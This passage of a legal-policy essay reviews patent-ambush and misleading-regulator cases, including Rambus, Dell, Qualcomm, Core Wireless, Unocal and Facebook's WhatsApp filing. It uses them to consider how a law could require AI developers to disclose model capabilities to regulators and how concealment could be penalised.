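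Williams relied on *NYNEX v. Discon*, a 1998 Supreme Court case, for the claim that overcharging by deceit is not monopolisation. In that case, a telephone company with a lawful monopoly allegedly hid a rebate scheme from regulators so that they would approve higher rates. The Court accepted that this would hurt customers, but held that the harm came from a lawful monopoly combined with deceiving a regulator, not from a less competitive market. The precedent suggests that competition law may offer little help when a company deceives a regulator without weakening its competitors.

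The court also doubted that Rambus had broken JEDEC's rules, although it did not decide the case on this point. Both sides agreed that Rambus held no essential patents when it attended its last meeting, and that when JEDEC issued the SDRAM standard, Rambus had no pending claims that products following the standard would necessarily infringe. The FTC's case therefore seemed to require a duty to disclose amendments that Rambus was still working on and had not yet filed. Five former committee members testified, some ambiguously, that this duty existed, and another testified that it did not. Williams thought this was weak support for reading such a duty into a policy about patents and pending patents. If competitors had to share what they would normally guard as trade secrets, one would expect clear rules requiring it.

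The court also had doubts about the evidence on DDR. The FTC relied partly on Rambus's silence after the 1995 survey, which had not asked about patents. Only one company made a disclosure at the next meeting. The court thought it unlikely that members had accepted a duty to disclose that began whenever a technology might someday become part of a standard, in this case more than two years later.

### Criticism of the ruling

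The FTC's *Petition of Respondent Federal Trade Commission for Rehearing En Banc* argued that the ruling contradicted the same court's 2001 decision against Microsoft. In that case, the government had to show only that the company's conduct "reasonably appears capable of making a significant contribution" to its monopoly. The court refused to make the government reconstruct what the market would have looked like if Microsoft had behaved properly, because this would encourage monopolists to act earlier and more aggressively. Instead, the wrongdoer had to bear the uncertainty about what would have happened.

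The FTC's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari*, which asked the Supreme Court to hear the case, also argued that whatever JEDEC decided, disclosure would have let it weigh the cost of Rambus's patents while it could still choose an alternative. The D.C. Circuit refused to rehear the case, and the Supreme Court declined to take it.

Culley, Dhanani and Dolmans (2012), in *Learning from Rambus*, also criticised the ruling. They proposed that competition law should sometimes oblige patent owners to alert manufacturers, so that the outcome would no longer depend on how a standards body had worded its policy. They are not neutral, because their law firm has acted in cases involving Rambus. Nor was the FTC, which was trying to save its own case.

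Even so, the argument about incentives is persuasive. When a company hides information, no one can see what others would have done with it, and the company should not benefit from that lack of evidence. The court's best answer is that monopoly law protects competition and does not punish every profitable lie. The FTC could also have pursued a separate charge in its complaint, unfair methods of competition, which one commissioner thought covered more conduct than monopolisation, but it did not.

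### The European settlement

The European Commission, which enforces competition law in the European Union, examined the same conduct and in 2007 formally accused Rambus of a patent ambush. Its preliminary view was that Rambus could not have charged the royalties it was then charging without the alleged ambush, according to ABC News' *European Commission Accuses Rambus of 'Patent Ambush'*. Culley and colleagues report that the Commission also thought JEDEC had had workable alternatives and that there was no evidence of patents on them, a more definite view than the FTC's.

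The European case ended in December 2009 with a settlement. The European Commission's press release *Antitrust* (2009) describes legally binding commitments by Rambus that capped its royalties for certain memory patents. Officials were concerned that Rambus might be abusing a dominant position by claiming excessive royalties. European law can thus treat the price as the abuse, while the D.C. Circuit required harm to competing technologies. Rambus (2009) emphasised that the settlement involved no fine and no finding of liability. Manufacturers got a limit on future royalties, but no court tested whether the officials could have proved their case.

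### Lessons for drafting a disclosure duty

None of these judges or officials was considering AI, so applying the cases to AI capabilities is an inference. JEDEC's policy failed most clearly on unfinished work. The patents that Rambus used against Infineon did not exist when Rambus was a member, and the important fact was that it was working towards them. A developer could likewise have a model still in training, or know that its existing model will become much more capable once engineers finish a new tool. If the duty covered only completed models and tests, the developer could truthfully report nothing and finish the work after the rule was final.

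A duty to disclose all plans would be too vague, for the reasons that worried both appeals courts. A regulator could instead list the events that require a report, such as a test result above a stated level or staff using a model for a named task. It could also justify a broader duty than JEDEC could, because a developer can report to a regulator in confidence. JEDEC's members would have been revealing their plans to direct competitors, which raises problems under competition law.

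The 1993 patent disclosure shows why the form of a report matters. A developer could hand over thousands of pages of test results without telling the regulator which of them affect the draft rule. The duty could require the developer to identify those results and explain how they affect the rule. It could also cover capabilities that the developer believes its model has but cannot prove. Rambus's staff kept quiet because of what they believed its patent claims covered, and the company escaped liability partly because they were wrong. A developer that believes its model has a capability and hides this from the regulator should not escape liability because later tests are inconclusive.

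Rambus also avoided any duty over the DDR standard by leaving before formal work began, although it had already learned which features JEDEC was considering. An AI developer could similarly leave a voluntary consultation or an industry group that is drafting technical standards for the regulator. Leaving would not avoid a duty that applied to every developer above a certain size, whether or not it took part. The duty would have to run from when the regulator starts gathering evidence until the rule is adopted. Starting it at the formal proposal could be too late, because officials may already have chosen their approach by then.

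Proving what would have happened with disclosure may be the hardest problem to solve by better drafting. The FTC had years of litigation, dozens of witnesses and revealing internal emails, and still could not say what one committee would have chosen. An AI regulator could testify about its own decision, but its officials would have an obvious interest in saying they would have written a stricter rule. The law could avoid the question by making it an offence to withhold a reportable capability, whether or not disclosure would have changed the rule. Courts would then consider the effect on the rule only when setting the penalty, and lawmakers could require the developer to prove that its silence had made no difference.

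## Qualcomm, Dell and later cases: losing the right that was hidden

The FTC could not prove that Rambus had broken competition law by hiding its patents. In other cases, US officials and courts have used a simpler remedy. A company that hides a patent from a standards body can no longer enforce it against anyone who follows the standard. The patent remains valid for other products, and nobody has to prove that the company gained a monopoly.

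### Dell's signed statements

In February 1992 the computer maker Dell joined the Video Electronics Standards Association (VESA), which was starting work on a standard called VL-bus. A bus carries data between a computer's processor and devices such as its screen and hard disk. Dell had received a patent in July 1991 that, it later said, gave it exclusive rights to the slot for the VL-bus card. The FTC's *Dell Computer Corp.; Consent Agreement With Analysis To Aid Public Comment* (1995) reports that VESA's ballot required each member's representative to sign a statement about patents. In both July and August 1992, a Dell representative voted for the standard and certified that, to the best of his knowledge, it infringed none of Dell's patents. Manufacturers sold more than 1.4 million computers with VL-bus in the next eight months, and Dell then told some of these manufacturers that they were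 violating its rights.

Dell settled with the FTC without admitting that it had broken the law. The FTC's final *Decision and Order*, issued in May 1996, barred Dell from enforcing the patent against users of VL-bus for the rest of the patent's life. The order also covered Dell's other patents for ten years. If a standards body asked Dell in writing about its patents and Dell intentionally left one out, it could not enforce that patent against the resulting standard.

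The FTC had better evidence against Dell than it later had against Rambus. VESA had asked a direct question and Dell had answered falsely, and there was evidence that VESA would have chosen an unpatented design if it had known about Dell's patent. But because Dell settled, no court reviewed the case. Commissioner Mary Azcuenaga dissented because the complaint did not allege that Dell had knowingly misled VESA. The majority said it had reason to believe the omission was "not inadvertent", and that its order did not create a general duty to search for patents.

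Azcuenaga also saw that if liability depended on the signed ballot, a company could avoid liability by not voting. An AI regulator could prevent this by requiring a signed statement from every developer. It would also have to specify who signs, because a statement made "to the best of my knowledge" is of little use if the signer has not seen the test results.

### Qualcomm and the video standard

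In late 2001 international standards organisations set up the Joint Video Team (JVT) to write H.264, a video compression standard, which they published in May 2003. The chip designer Qualcomm took part but did not disclose two of its video compression patents, which dated from 1995 and 1996. In October 2005 it sued a competitor, Broadcom, claiming that Broadcom's H.264 products infringed both.

The judges had to decide whether Qualcomm had owed the JVT any disclosure, because nobody at the company had signed a false certificate. The JVT's written policy said that members "are encouraged to disclose as soon as possible" and should do so "on a best effort basis". Qualcomm argued that only members who submitted technical proposals had a duty to disclose. The Federal Circuit rejected this argument in *Qualcomm Incorporated v. Broadcom Corporation* (2008). The judges read "encouraged" as referring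 to how soon members should disclose, not to whether they had to. Qualcomm admitted that it had made no effort to disclose. The JVT's parent organisations also required disclosure before they approved a standard.

The judges added that if the text was ambiguous, the members' understanding of it would settle the matter. The JVT's chairman had discussed the patent policy at every meeting, and members had sometimes disclosed patents without making a proposal. The court had inferred a duty for JEDEC's members in the same way, but had not held Rambus liable because the company's pending claims did not cover the standard. Qualcomm's patents had already been granted, and its own expert testified that they covered H.264.

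The jury found that Broadcom had not infringed the patents, so Qualcomm argued that it had no duty to disclose them. The Federal Circuit disagreed, holding that members had to disclose any patent that "reasonably might be necessary" to follow the standard, even if it later turned out not to be. Qualcomm had sued Broadcom for following H.264, which made it hard to claim that its patents had never seemed relevant. A similar test for AI would require developers to report any capability that reasonably might affect a rule.

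Throughout the lawsuit, Qualcomm insisted that it had not taken part in the JVT's work before the standard came out. Broadcom found one public document that suggested otherwise, a December 2002 membership list with a Qualcomm employee's email address on it. Near the end of the trial, in January 2007, a Qualcomm witness testified that she had emails the company had said did not exist. Qualcomm produced 21 of those emails that day and more than 200,000 further pages of emails and documents after the trial. The documents showed that Qualcomm had participated since January 2002. Employees had discussed "extending" its patents to cover the standard and "monitoring" the JVT "from a distance".

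The trial judge ordered Qualcomm to pay Broadcom's legal fees. A magistrate judge also referred six of Qualcomm's lawyers to the California State Bar, but the district court later cancelled the part of the order that concerned the lawyers and sent it back for further proceedings, according to a correction to the Federal Circuit's appeal ruling, *Qualcomm v. Broadcom* (2009). Broadcom nearly missed the evidence even though it had a court's help and a strong financial reason to look. A regulator that depended on a developer's written answers could miss such evidence altogether.

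The trial judge had also declared the two patents unenforceable against everyone, for any product. The appeal court narrowed this to products that follow H.264, because neither company had shown any connection between the patents and other products. It held that a remedy must be "properly limited in relation to the underlying breach". Qualcomm could still sue a manufacturer that used its technique in a device that did not follow H.264.

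### A false promise about licences

The two companies fought a separate case over UMTS, a mobile-phone standard. Broadcom accused Qualcomm of making a false promise about its licence terms, not of hiding a patent. The European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) had included Qualcomm's technology in the standard after the company promised to license it on FRAND terms. Broadcom alleged that Qualcomm never meant to keep that promise and later charged some companies higher royalties than others.

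A lower court dismissed Broadcom's case against Qualcomm, reasoning that any standard eliminates competition between technologies, whichever one the group chooses. The Third Circuit revived the case in *Broadcom Corp. v. Qualcomm Inc* (2007). According to Mondaq's *Third Circuit finds false FRAND commitments actionable under the antitrust laws*, a plaintiff must show that the patent owner's licensing promise was intentionally false, that the standards body relied on it, and that the owner then broke it. The judges were deciding only whether the case could proceed, so they assumed that Broadcom's allegations were true.

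The Third Circuit also noted that companies lobbying the government may have broad immunity from competition law, even when they use deception. Companies have less of this protection when they deal with private standards bodies, which is one reason the claim could go ahead. A developer that deceived an AI regulator might be able to invoke the immunity.

### Implied waiver and *Core Wireless*

To waive a right is to give it up. Qualcomm had plainly meant to keep its patent rights and collect royalties, so the Federal Circuit relied on implied waiver. This applies when an owner's conduct is so inconsistent with an intention to enforce a right that other people can reasonably believe the owner has given it up. In cases about standards, a company accused of infringement has to prove two elements by clear and convincing evidence:

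1. The patent owner had a duty to disclose the patent to the standards body.
2. The patent owner breached that duty.

A later case added another condition. In November 1997 Jarkko Oksala, an engineer at Nokia, wrote an internal report about a more efficient way for phones and base stations to coordinate their timing. He wrote that competitors were likely to want the invention because it would become part of GPRS, a mobile data standard that ETSI was writing. Nokia proposed the method to ETSI and applied for a Finnish patent within days. In January 1998 ETSI chose a similar proposal from Ericsson, which made the method optional. Nokia did not tell ETSI about its patent application until July 2002.

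The licensing company Core Wireless later acquired the resulting patent and sued Apple. *Fed. Circ. Reverses Part Of $7.3M Apple Patent Verdict* (Bultman, 2018) reports that a jury awarded Core Wireless $7.3 million for this patent and one other. The trial judge found that Nokia had no duty to disclose, because ETSI had rejected its proposal and the patent's claims were not final until 2002.

In *Core Wireless Licensing v. Apple Inc.* (2018), the Federal Circuit rejected both reasons. ETSI's policy covered rights that "might be essential if that proposal is adopted", so the duty began when Nokia made its proposal, whatever ETSI later decided. The policy also covered pending applications. This duty is broader than the one Rambus escaped, but it still does not clearly cover amendments that a company is planning but has not filed.

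The ruling rests on little evidence about ETSI's policy. The only witness who explained it was a former chairman of ETSI's board testifying for Apple, and Core Wireless called no expert to contradict him. Cohen (2025), in *Disclosures and Enforceability of Standard-Essential Patents*, argues that the court misread the policy, because nobody can infringe a patent application and so an application cannot be "essential". However, the policy's definition of intellectual property rights included applications, which weakens this objection.

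The appeal court left the trial court to decide whether to cancel Core Wireless's rights. That depended on whether Nokia or Core Wireless had benefited unfairly from Nokia's silence, or whether Nokia's misconduct was so egregious that the benefit did not matter. In the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Defendant's Motion for a Finding of Unenforceability* (2019), the judge found that Nokia's conduct was not egregious, because it had said nothing false, but that its silence had brought an unfair benefit. The patent had become essential to GPRS, and its owner had licensed it, as part of a larger collection, to companies including Microsoft and Sony.

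Core Wireless, by then renamed Conversant, replied that it had promised FRAND terms. The judge answered that the issue was whether the company should have been able to ask others to take a licence at all. The company also argued that Apple had not proved the benefit came from Nokia's silence. The judge did not require that proof, and thought there was a "reasonable possibility" that ETSI would have left the patented method out of the standard. The FTC had lost the Rambus case on this point, so the lower standard of proof makes forfeiture much easier to obtain. The parties dropped their appeal in 2020, so no higher court reviewed the ruling.

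A judge at the US International Trade Commission, which can block imports that infringe patents, followed the same reasoning in 2022. *ITC Judge Rules Patents Unenforceable for Deliberate Late Disclosure as Standard-Essential* (Shuman, 2022) reports that Philips had declared several patents to ETSI six years late. A Philips manager testified that the licensing programme had "been dormant waiting for a significant market to develop". Cohen notes that the full Commission decided the case on other grounds and took no position on implied waiver.

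### Courts that excused late disclosure

Three days before the Californian ruling against Conversant, an appeal court in The Hague reached nearly the opposite conclusion about ETSI's policy. According to Cohen, the judges in *Philips v. Asus* held that disclosure at ETSI is mainly meant to obtain a FRAND promise. Engineers there look for the best technical solution and generally leave licensing aside. Late disclosure therefore did no harm if the owner eventually made the promise, and the judges did not believe that ETSI would have chosen another technology.

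Germany's Federal Court of Justice also rejected a patent ambush defence, in *Sisvel v. Haier* (2020). The court held that Haier could raise the defence only against the patents' original owners, who had belonged to the standards body, not against Sisvel, which acquired them later. Haier had also failed to show that the standard would have been different. If AI law followed the German approach, a developer might escape the consequences of hiding a capability by selling the model to another company.

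In *Optis v. Apple* (2021), the High Court in London considered a patent that had once belonged to Ericsson. Apple argued that ETSI's members had relied on Ericsson's silence and had lost the chance to choose an unpatented design. The judge found that ETSI's policy set no definite deadline for declaring patents and that Ericsson had declared this one about as promptly as other members usually did. Everyone in the working group knew the field was full of patents, so nobody could reasonably have assumed that Ericsson's proposal was free of them. There was no equally good alternative, and the group would have chosen the proposal anyway.

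A federal court in Texas also ruled against Apple in a related case. Well over 95% of declarations to ETSI came after the technical content of the standard was fixed, and ETSI knew this but did nothing. Members' habits had helped to create a duty in the Qualcomm case, but here they helped lead the court to conclude that the earlier owners had not breached any duty. An AI regulator that routinely accepted late reports could likewise find it hard to penalise a developer for sending one.

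The standards bodies' aims explain part of the disagreement. The JVT wanted a basic version of H.264 that anyone could use without paying royalties, so its members needed to know about patents. If ETSI's engineers ignore patents, hiding one has less effect on the standard. AI regulators are more like the JVT, because they cannot set a sensible capability threshold without knowing what models can do.

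### What an AI developer could lose

Extending forfeiture to hidden capabilities is an inference from these cases. The remedy works unusually well for patents because the owner has to reveal the patent to profit from it. Qualcomm could not collect royalties on H.264 without telling manufacturers which patents they were infringing, and Broadcom then had a reason to investigate. A developer that hides a capability profits from a lenient rule by carrying on as before and never has to reveal the capability, so someone else has to discover it.

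Forfeiture can also leave a patent owner worse off than if it had been honest. The owner of the bicycle latch patent could have received up to five cents per plug by disclosing the patent. It hid the patent hoping to get $2.05 per plug, but it gets nothing if a court refuses to enforce the patent.

The mildest equivalent for AI would be to take away a safe harbour, a rule that protects a company from liability if it follows certain steps. Suppose the law presumes that a developer took reasonable care if its model passed official tests. A developer that had hidden a capability those tests should have covered would lose this presumption when someone harmed by the model sued. Like Broadcom, the injured person would have an incentive to search for evidence of the concealment. But this penalty would be weaker than losing a patent, because the developer would lose nothing if nobody sued and could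 still win by proving that it had been careful.

A regulator could instead withdraw an exemption. Suppose a developer hides a capability and so avoids safety tests that would cost it $10 million a year. If the regulator finds out after three years and withdraws the exemption, the developer has to start paying for the tests, as an honest company would have from the start, but it keeps the $30 million it saved. To deter concealment as forfeiture does, the law would have to go further, for example by denying exemptions to the developer's later models for several years. The FTC's order against Dell similarly covered its other patents for ten years.

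Withdrawing one developer's exemption also leaves the lenient rule in place for other developers, whereas every manufacturer that used VL-bus benefited when Dell lost the right to enforce its patent. If several developers have models with the same capability, the regulator still has to change the rule.

The harshest option is to withdraw permission to deploy the model. Dell lost possible royalties but could still sell computers. A developer that had to take its main model off the market could lose most of its income, and innocent customers would lose a product they relied on. By the Federal Circuit's reasoning in the Qualcomm case, a total ban would often be too broad. A regulator could limit the ban to uses connected with the hidden capability. For example, if a developer had concealed how well its model could break into computer systems, the regulator could suspend the model's use for security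 work until independent tests were complete.

Such severe penalties might also encourage developers to report too much. Kidon IP's *Disclosures And Enforceability Of Standard-Essential Patents* argues that *Core Wireless* has pushed companies to declare patents earlier and more broadly, at the expense of accuracy. A developer afraid of losing its market could report every capability it could imagine, making the important ones hard to find. A ban on deployment would also do little about a model the developer uses only internally, unless the law counted internal use as deployment. Without such a provision, the threat of a ban would give the developer another reason to keep its most capable model to itself.

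## Unocal: patents hidden during a government rulemaking

In the early 1990s the oil company Unocal kept a patent application from a public agency that was writing a binding rule. Its case is the closest precedent for a developer hiding a capability from a regulator, because Rambus, Dell and Qualcomm kept their patents from private standards bodies. The FTC accused Unocal of fraud and took the case to trial, but the two sides settled before a judge ruled on the facts.

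### The gasoline rule and the patent

In the late 1980s, Los Angeles air violated pollution standards on two days out of three. A 1988 change in state law required the California Air Resources Board to reduce vehicle emissions through steps that were "necessary, cost-effective, and technologically feasible". The board decided to set limits on the physical and chemical properties of gasoline. Refiners would have to spend billions of dollars on new equipment to comply, so the rule would be hard to reverse.

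Unocal wanted to know which properties of gasoline most affected emissions. In early 1990, two of its scientists ran 15 test fuels through a single Oldsmobile and measured the exhaust. The company then paid for a larger study with ten cars. The scientists used the results to derive equations that predicted a fuel's emissions from its properties. One important property was T50, the temperature at which half of the fuel has evaporated. Unocal applied for a patent on gasoline with particular ranges of T50 and several other properties.

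The FTC's *Complaint*, issued in March 2003, gives most of the dates below.

| Date | Rulemaking | Patent |
|---|---|---|
| December 1990 | The board is consulting companies | Unocal files its application |
| June 1991 | Unocal presents its research to the board's staff | Managers have decided not to mention the application |
| July 1991 | Unocal sends its equations and asks the board to keep them confidential, as they may give it "a competitive advantage" | The application is pending |
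| August 1991 | Unocal writes that its data are now "non-proprietary" and available to everyone | The application is pending |
| November 1991 | The board adopts limits on eight properties | Unocal's pending claims cover five of the eight |
| March 1992 | The rule awaits final approval | Unocal amends its claims to match the rule more closely |
| July 1992 | The rule awaits final approval | Unocal learns that the Patent Office will allow most of its claims |
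| November 1992 | The rule receives final approval | Unocal has still not told the board |
| February 1994 | Refiners are rebuilding their plants | Unocal receives its first patent |
| January 1995 | The rule will take effect in 14 months | Unocal announces the patent |

Six large refiners sued to cancel the patent and lost. A jury ordered them to pay Unocal 5.75 cents for each infringing gallon they sold between March and July 1996. They paid $91 million, including legal costs.

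The FTC estimated that the same royalty on all of California's summer gasoline would cost more than $500 million a year. The state used about 14.8 billion gallons a year, and the summer requirements applied for up to eight months, so the royalty would cover roughly 9.9 billion gallons and come to about $567 million. Unocal's economist had testified that drivers would bear 90% of any royalty, which would be about $510 million.

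Drivers would probably have paid less than that, because the estimate assumes that every gallon infringed and that every refiner paid the jury's rate. Unocal offered licences at 1.2 to 3.4 cents a gallon. It later put its rate at 1.6 cents for refiners whose gasoline all infringed, which would come to about $158 million a year. Unocal also said refiners had found ways to avoid the patent at almost no cost, but the FTC alleged avoiding it was impractical.

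### Unocal's defence

Unocal's *Respondent's Post-Trial Brief* sets out the company's arguments and evidence that it neither lied nor broke any duty to disclose, and that its silence did not change the rule.

The main dispute was over the word "non-proprietary". The FTC said that Unocal had used the word to suggest that it would not enforce any rights over its research. Unocal replied that the word meant "not confidential". The subject line of Unocal's August letter was about the public availability of data, which the board had asked it to release. Exxon also used "proprietary" to mean confidential, stamping confidential documents "Exxon Proprietary". Peter Venturini, who ran the rulemaking for the board, testified that "the thought did not occur" that the letter concerned patents. Unocal never charged anyone for using the data.

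The FTC's reading was still plausible. Unocal had asked for confidentiality because its equations might give it a competitive advantage, so a reader could take the August letter to mean that Unocal was giving up that advantage too. But Venturini's testimony suggests that the board's staff were not thinking about patents.

Unocal also pointed out that the board never asked any company about patents and had no written policy requiring anyone to disclose them. During its previous gasoline rulemaking, the board had learned that Unocal had a "patent-pending development" and did not follow up. Unocal's chief legal officer, Charles Strathman, made a similar argument in Oil & Gas Journal's *FTC* (2003), adding that Chevron and ARCO had not told the board about their pending patent applications either. Patent applications were confidential by law. When the board voted in November 1991, the Patent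 Office had so far rejected all of Unocal's claims.

The evidence conflicts on whether disclosure would have changed the rule. In April 1991, Toyota had urged the board to regulate T50, and two weeks before Unocal's presentation, the staff had asked ARCO about the T50 of its cleaner gasoline. The board published a draft limit on T50 on 1 August, almost four weeks before the "non-proprietary" letter, so the letter cannot have caused that draft. Unocal also opposed the limit. It wanted the board instead to let refiners use any recipe that a mathematical model predicted would be clean enough, which would have suited one of Unocal's refineries.

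However, Unocal's research was central to the board's official explanation of the rule. In the FTC's 2004 ruling, *Opinion of the Commission*, Muris quoted the board's statement that the results of Unocal's study "form the basis for the T50 specification". If the board had known about the patent application, it could also have dropped or changed the limit at any time before the final vote.

It is also unclear whether the royalty would have made the rule too expensive. The board expected the rule to cost 12 to 17 cents a gallon, and when Unocal warned that it would cost more, the board replied that even 23 cents would be acceptable. Adding the jury's royalty of 5.75 cents to the board's highest estimate gives 22.75 cents. A board official testified that the board would have adopted the federal gasoline standards if it had known about the patent. But the FTC's economist, Carl Shapiro, could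 not rule out that the board's actual rule was its best choice even with the royalties. The FTC's evidence therefore had the same gap as in the Rambus case.

Unocal's internal documents looked worse for the company. In December 1990 the two scientists told their managers that licences could bring in $114 million a year, and they later made a poster showing a pot of gold and the figure $1 billion. They testified that they had invented the numbers to win funding for their research. The executive who set Unocal's lobbying strategy said patents were "a big black hole" to him and he had wanted only to limit spending at the refineries.

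### Why antitrust law protects lobbying

Unocal argued that even if it had misled the board, antitrust law could not punish it for lobbying. It relied on the Noerr-Pennington doctrine, named after two Supreme Court cases. In *Noerr* (1961), railroads had campaigned for laws that would hurt trucking companies, and their publicity firm wrote material and passed it off as the views of independent citizens. The Court thought this unethical but held that antitrust law did not forbid it. It reasoned that a democratic government needs people to tell it what they want, and that the US Constitution protects their right to petition it. In *Pennington* (1965), the Court applied the same principle to lobbying executive officials.

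The protection does not cover a "sham", such as filing baseless objections merely to delay a competitor. The Supreme Court has also suggested that companies may lose the protection if they lie in court or in similar proceedings, where judges rely on the parties for facts, but it has not settled how far this exception extends.

In a rulemaking, officials make general rules, as legislators do, but they often have to justify them with evidence, as in a court case. In November 2003 an administrative judge at the FTC treated the gasoline rulemaking as lawmaking and dismissed the case against Unocal. The judge also ruled that the agency had no authority over the patent questions in the case. The Air Resources Board itself then supported the FTC's appeal, in the California Attorney General's *Brief of the States of California, Arizona, Connecticut, Hawaii, Idaho, Illinois, Kentucky* (2004).

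### The FTC's conditions for losing protection

In July 2004 the commissioners unanimously reinstated the case. Timothy Muris, their chairman, wrote that a company can lose its protection in limited circumstances, "such as when" it meets these conditions:

1. The proceeding is outside the political arena.
2. The company's misstatement is deliberate.
3. Someone can check the misstatement against specific facts.
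4. The misstatement is central to the outcome.
5. A court can show its effect and remedy it without undermining the agency that the company deceived.

To decide whether a proceeding is political, Muris asked whether officials expect the truth, how much discretion they have, whether they depend on the company for the facts, and whether anyone can trace the effect of its statements. In one case he cited, natural gas producers allegedly filed false forecasts with a Texas regulator, which used them in a formula that set each producer's quota. The regulator had no practical way to check the forecasts, and a federal appeals court refused to protect the producers.

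Muris thought the gasoline rulemaking could also be non-political. The board had to keep a record of its evidence and give written reasons, and a court could overturn a rule that lacked enough support. Only Unocal knew what its patent application covered and how it planned to use it. The remedy was simple, because the FTC could stop Unocal from enforcing its patents and leave the gasoline rule as it was. Even if Unocal lost its protection, the FTC would still have to prove that its conduct had harmed competition.

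The ruling assumed that the FTC's allegations were true, as courts do when deciding whether a case may go to trial. Muris wrote, "None of the alleged facts have been proved or disproved." The ruling therefore set out when a company could be liable for misleading a rulemaker, but did not find that Unocal had done so.

It is also a weaker precedent than an appeals court decision. The commissioners ruled on a complaint their own agency had brought, and no court reviewed their reasoning. Muris cited many decisions suggesting that a party can lose protection by lying, but acknowledged that the Third Circuit was sceptical. In that court's leading case, a hospital had allegedly told health officials that its new surgical facility was nearly finished when only the shell existed. The court protected the hospital, partly because the officials had done their own investigation and had let both sides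 correct the record.

Unocal later argued that the trial showed the gasoline rulemaking was thoroughly political. An ARCO representative had attended dozens of meetings with the board's officials, and ARCO had lobbied two governors. Texaco's lobbyists had planned to respond with "overwhelming political opposition". This was a good argument against treating the board like a court, but a company's patent application is still a matter of fact, even when companies lobby over how strict a rule should be.

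### The trial and the Chevron merger

The trial lasted from October 2004 to January 2005. After both sides had filed their opening briefs, the oil company ChevronTexaco agreed to buy Unocal, and in April the judge postponed the reply briefs because of the deal. In June the FTC announced a settlement that also approved the $18 billion merger. Chevron and Unocal agreed to stop enforcing the gasoline patents, drop their lawsuits and release the patents to the public. Unocal did not admit breaking the law, and the judge never issued a decision.

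The FTC said it had obtained everything it wanted from the original case. That does not show the FTC would have won, because the companies had an $18 billion deal waiting for approval, while Unocal had publicly estimated its licensing income at no more than $150 million a year. The FTC also had a new reason to press for concessions, because it feared that Chevron would use the patents to coordinate with competing refiners.

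### A lie, a half-truth and silence about an AI model

Applying these conditions to AI is an inference. Suppose a regulator proposes requiring developers to pay for outside safety tests on any model that breaks into a company's computer network in at least half of its attempts. The best public models succeed in 20% of attempts, so the regulator is considering a two-year delay. One developer wants the delay and has an undisclosed model that succeeds in 60% of attempts. It can respond to the proposal in three ways.

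| Response | What the regulator would have to prove | Likely result under the FTC's conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Lie: "None of our models succeeds in more than 20% of attempts." | The developer knew about the 60% result, and the false figure led to the delay | Could lose protection |
| Half-truth: "Our newest model succeeds in 20% of attempts, so the rule can wait." | The developer meant the regulator to think that this covered its internal models | Uncertain |
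| Silence: the developer objects to the cost of testing and does not mention what its models can do | The developer had a duty to mention the 60% result | Probably keeps protection |

The lie comes closest to meeting the conditions. The developer's test records would show the result and who had seen it. If the regulator relied on the 20% figure in its written reasons for the delay, the lie would also be central. The developer might reply that the 60% result required unusual tools and that the model succeeded in only 20% of attempts without them. The regulator could prevent this defense by specifying the tools and prompts in its question. A vaguer claim, such as "our models pose little risk", would be hard to disprove because it is mostly an opinion.

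Antitrust liability also depends on what kind of body is writing the rule. A regulator that must justify its rule with evidence would resemble the Air Resources Board, although the developer could argue that deciding how much risk to accept is a political choice. If a legislature were writing the threshold into a statute, even a deliberate lie probably wouldn't violate antitrust law.

The half-truth is harder to punish because the 20% figure is accurate for the developer's newest product. The FTC similarly accused Unocal of giving the board some facts while suppressing others that would have changed their meaning. But the developer could say "newest model" meant the newest one on sale, just as Unocal said "non-proprietary" meant "not confidential". The regulator could ask whether the figure covered every model in use inside the company, and the developer would then have to tell the truth,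 lie or refuse to answer.

A company that stays silent gives the regulator no statement to check. Muris wrote that misrepresentations include important omissions, but he supported this with a case about the Patent Office, where applicants have a legal duty to disclose information that bears on their application. People who comment on a proposed rule usually have no such duty. The courts in the Rambus and Qualcomm cases inferred a duty to disclose partly from how members of a standards body treated each other. Companies in a public rulemaking have not joined a common body, and their conduct in California suggested no such duty, since Chevron and ARCO had apparently kept quiet about their patent applications too.

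Even the lie might not break antitrust law. A two-year delay would help every developer with a capable model, so it might not harm competition. The lie could break the law if it burdened only competitors. Suppose the regulator planned to test only models trained with computing power above some threshold, and the developer had trained its undisclosed model with less. By falsely assuring the regulator that no model below the threshold could break into networks, the developer could escape the tests while its competitors paid for them.

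The remedy would also be harder than in Unocal's case, because the regulator would have to reopen its own rule to undo the delay. An AI law could avoid both problems by directly prohibiting false and misleading statements to the regulator, as European merger law does, with penalties that do not depend on harm to competition. Muris noted that the Supreme Court does not give constitutional protection to deliberate lies in petitions to the government.

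To cover developers who stay silent, the law would need a written duty to report relevant capabilities, which would raise questions about compelled speech. Under such a duty, developers could no longer argue that the regulator never asked. The duty would also have to require updates. When the Air Resources Board adopted its limits in November 1991, Unocal could truthfully have said that the Patent Office had rejected all its claims. By July 1992 it knew that most of them would succeed, and the rule was still four months from final approval.

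## Facebook, General Electric and Boeing: misdescribing a technology to regulators

European merger law directly forbids companies to mislead a regulator, unlike the competition law that the FTC used against Unocal. Before completing a large merger, companies must describe it to the European Commission on a standard form and declare that their answers are true, correct and complete to the best of their knowledge. The Commission can fine a company up to 1% of its annual revenue for an incorrect or misleading answer, whether deliberate or careless.

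The law firm Cleary Gottlieb (2017) notes that the Commission had rarely used its fining power since 1990, and that fines could not exceed €50,000 until a 2004 reform. In two later cases, Facebook and General Electric had misdescribed what their technology could do or would soon do. Those cases, and a US prosecution of Boeing, resemble hiding an AI capability more closely than the patent cases do.

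### Facebook's answer about matching users

In August 2014 Facebook notified the Commission that it planned to buy the messaging service WhatsApp. The Commission wanted to know whether Facebook could automatically match its users' accounts with their WhatsApp accounts. Facebook wrote on the notification form that it would be unable to do this reliably. On 18 September the Commission asked directly about matching, and Facebook repeated its answer five days later. The Commission approved the purchase in October.

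Automatic matching was already technically possible in 2014 and Facebook's staff knew it, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Facebook €110 million for providing misleading information about WhatsApp takeover* (2017). The Commission's *Final Report of the Hearing Officer* on the case describes how the matter came up again in 2016. In June, Facebook sent officials a paper about planned product improvements, which relied on a form of matching that was "not widely available in 2014". Officials demanded more information in July. In August, WhatsApp announced new terms of service that let it link users' phone numbers with their Facebook identities.

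Facebook admitted in March 2017 that it had negligently given incorrect or misleading information. Two months later the Commission fined it €110 million for two infringements, one on the form and one in the September reply. The fine would have been higher if Facebook had not cooperated. The Commission called Facebook's conduct "at least negligent", leaving open whether it was deliberate. BusinessLIVE's *European Commission imposes biggest penalty for Facebook breach* (2017) reports that Facebook said it had acted in good faith.

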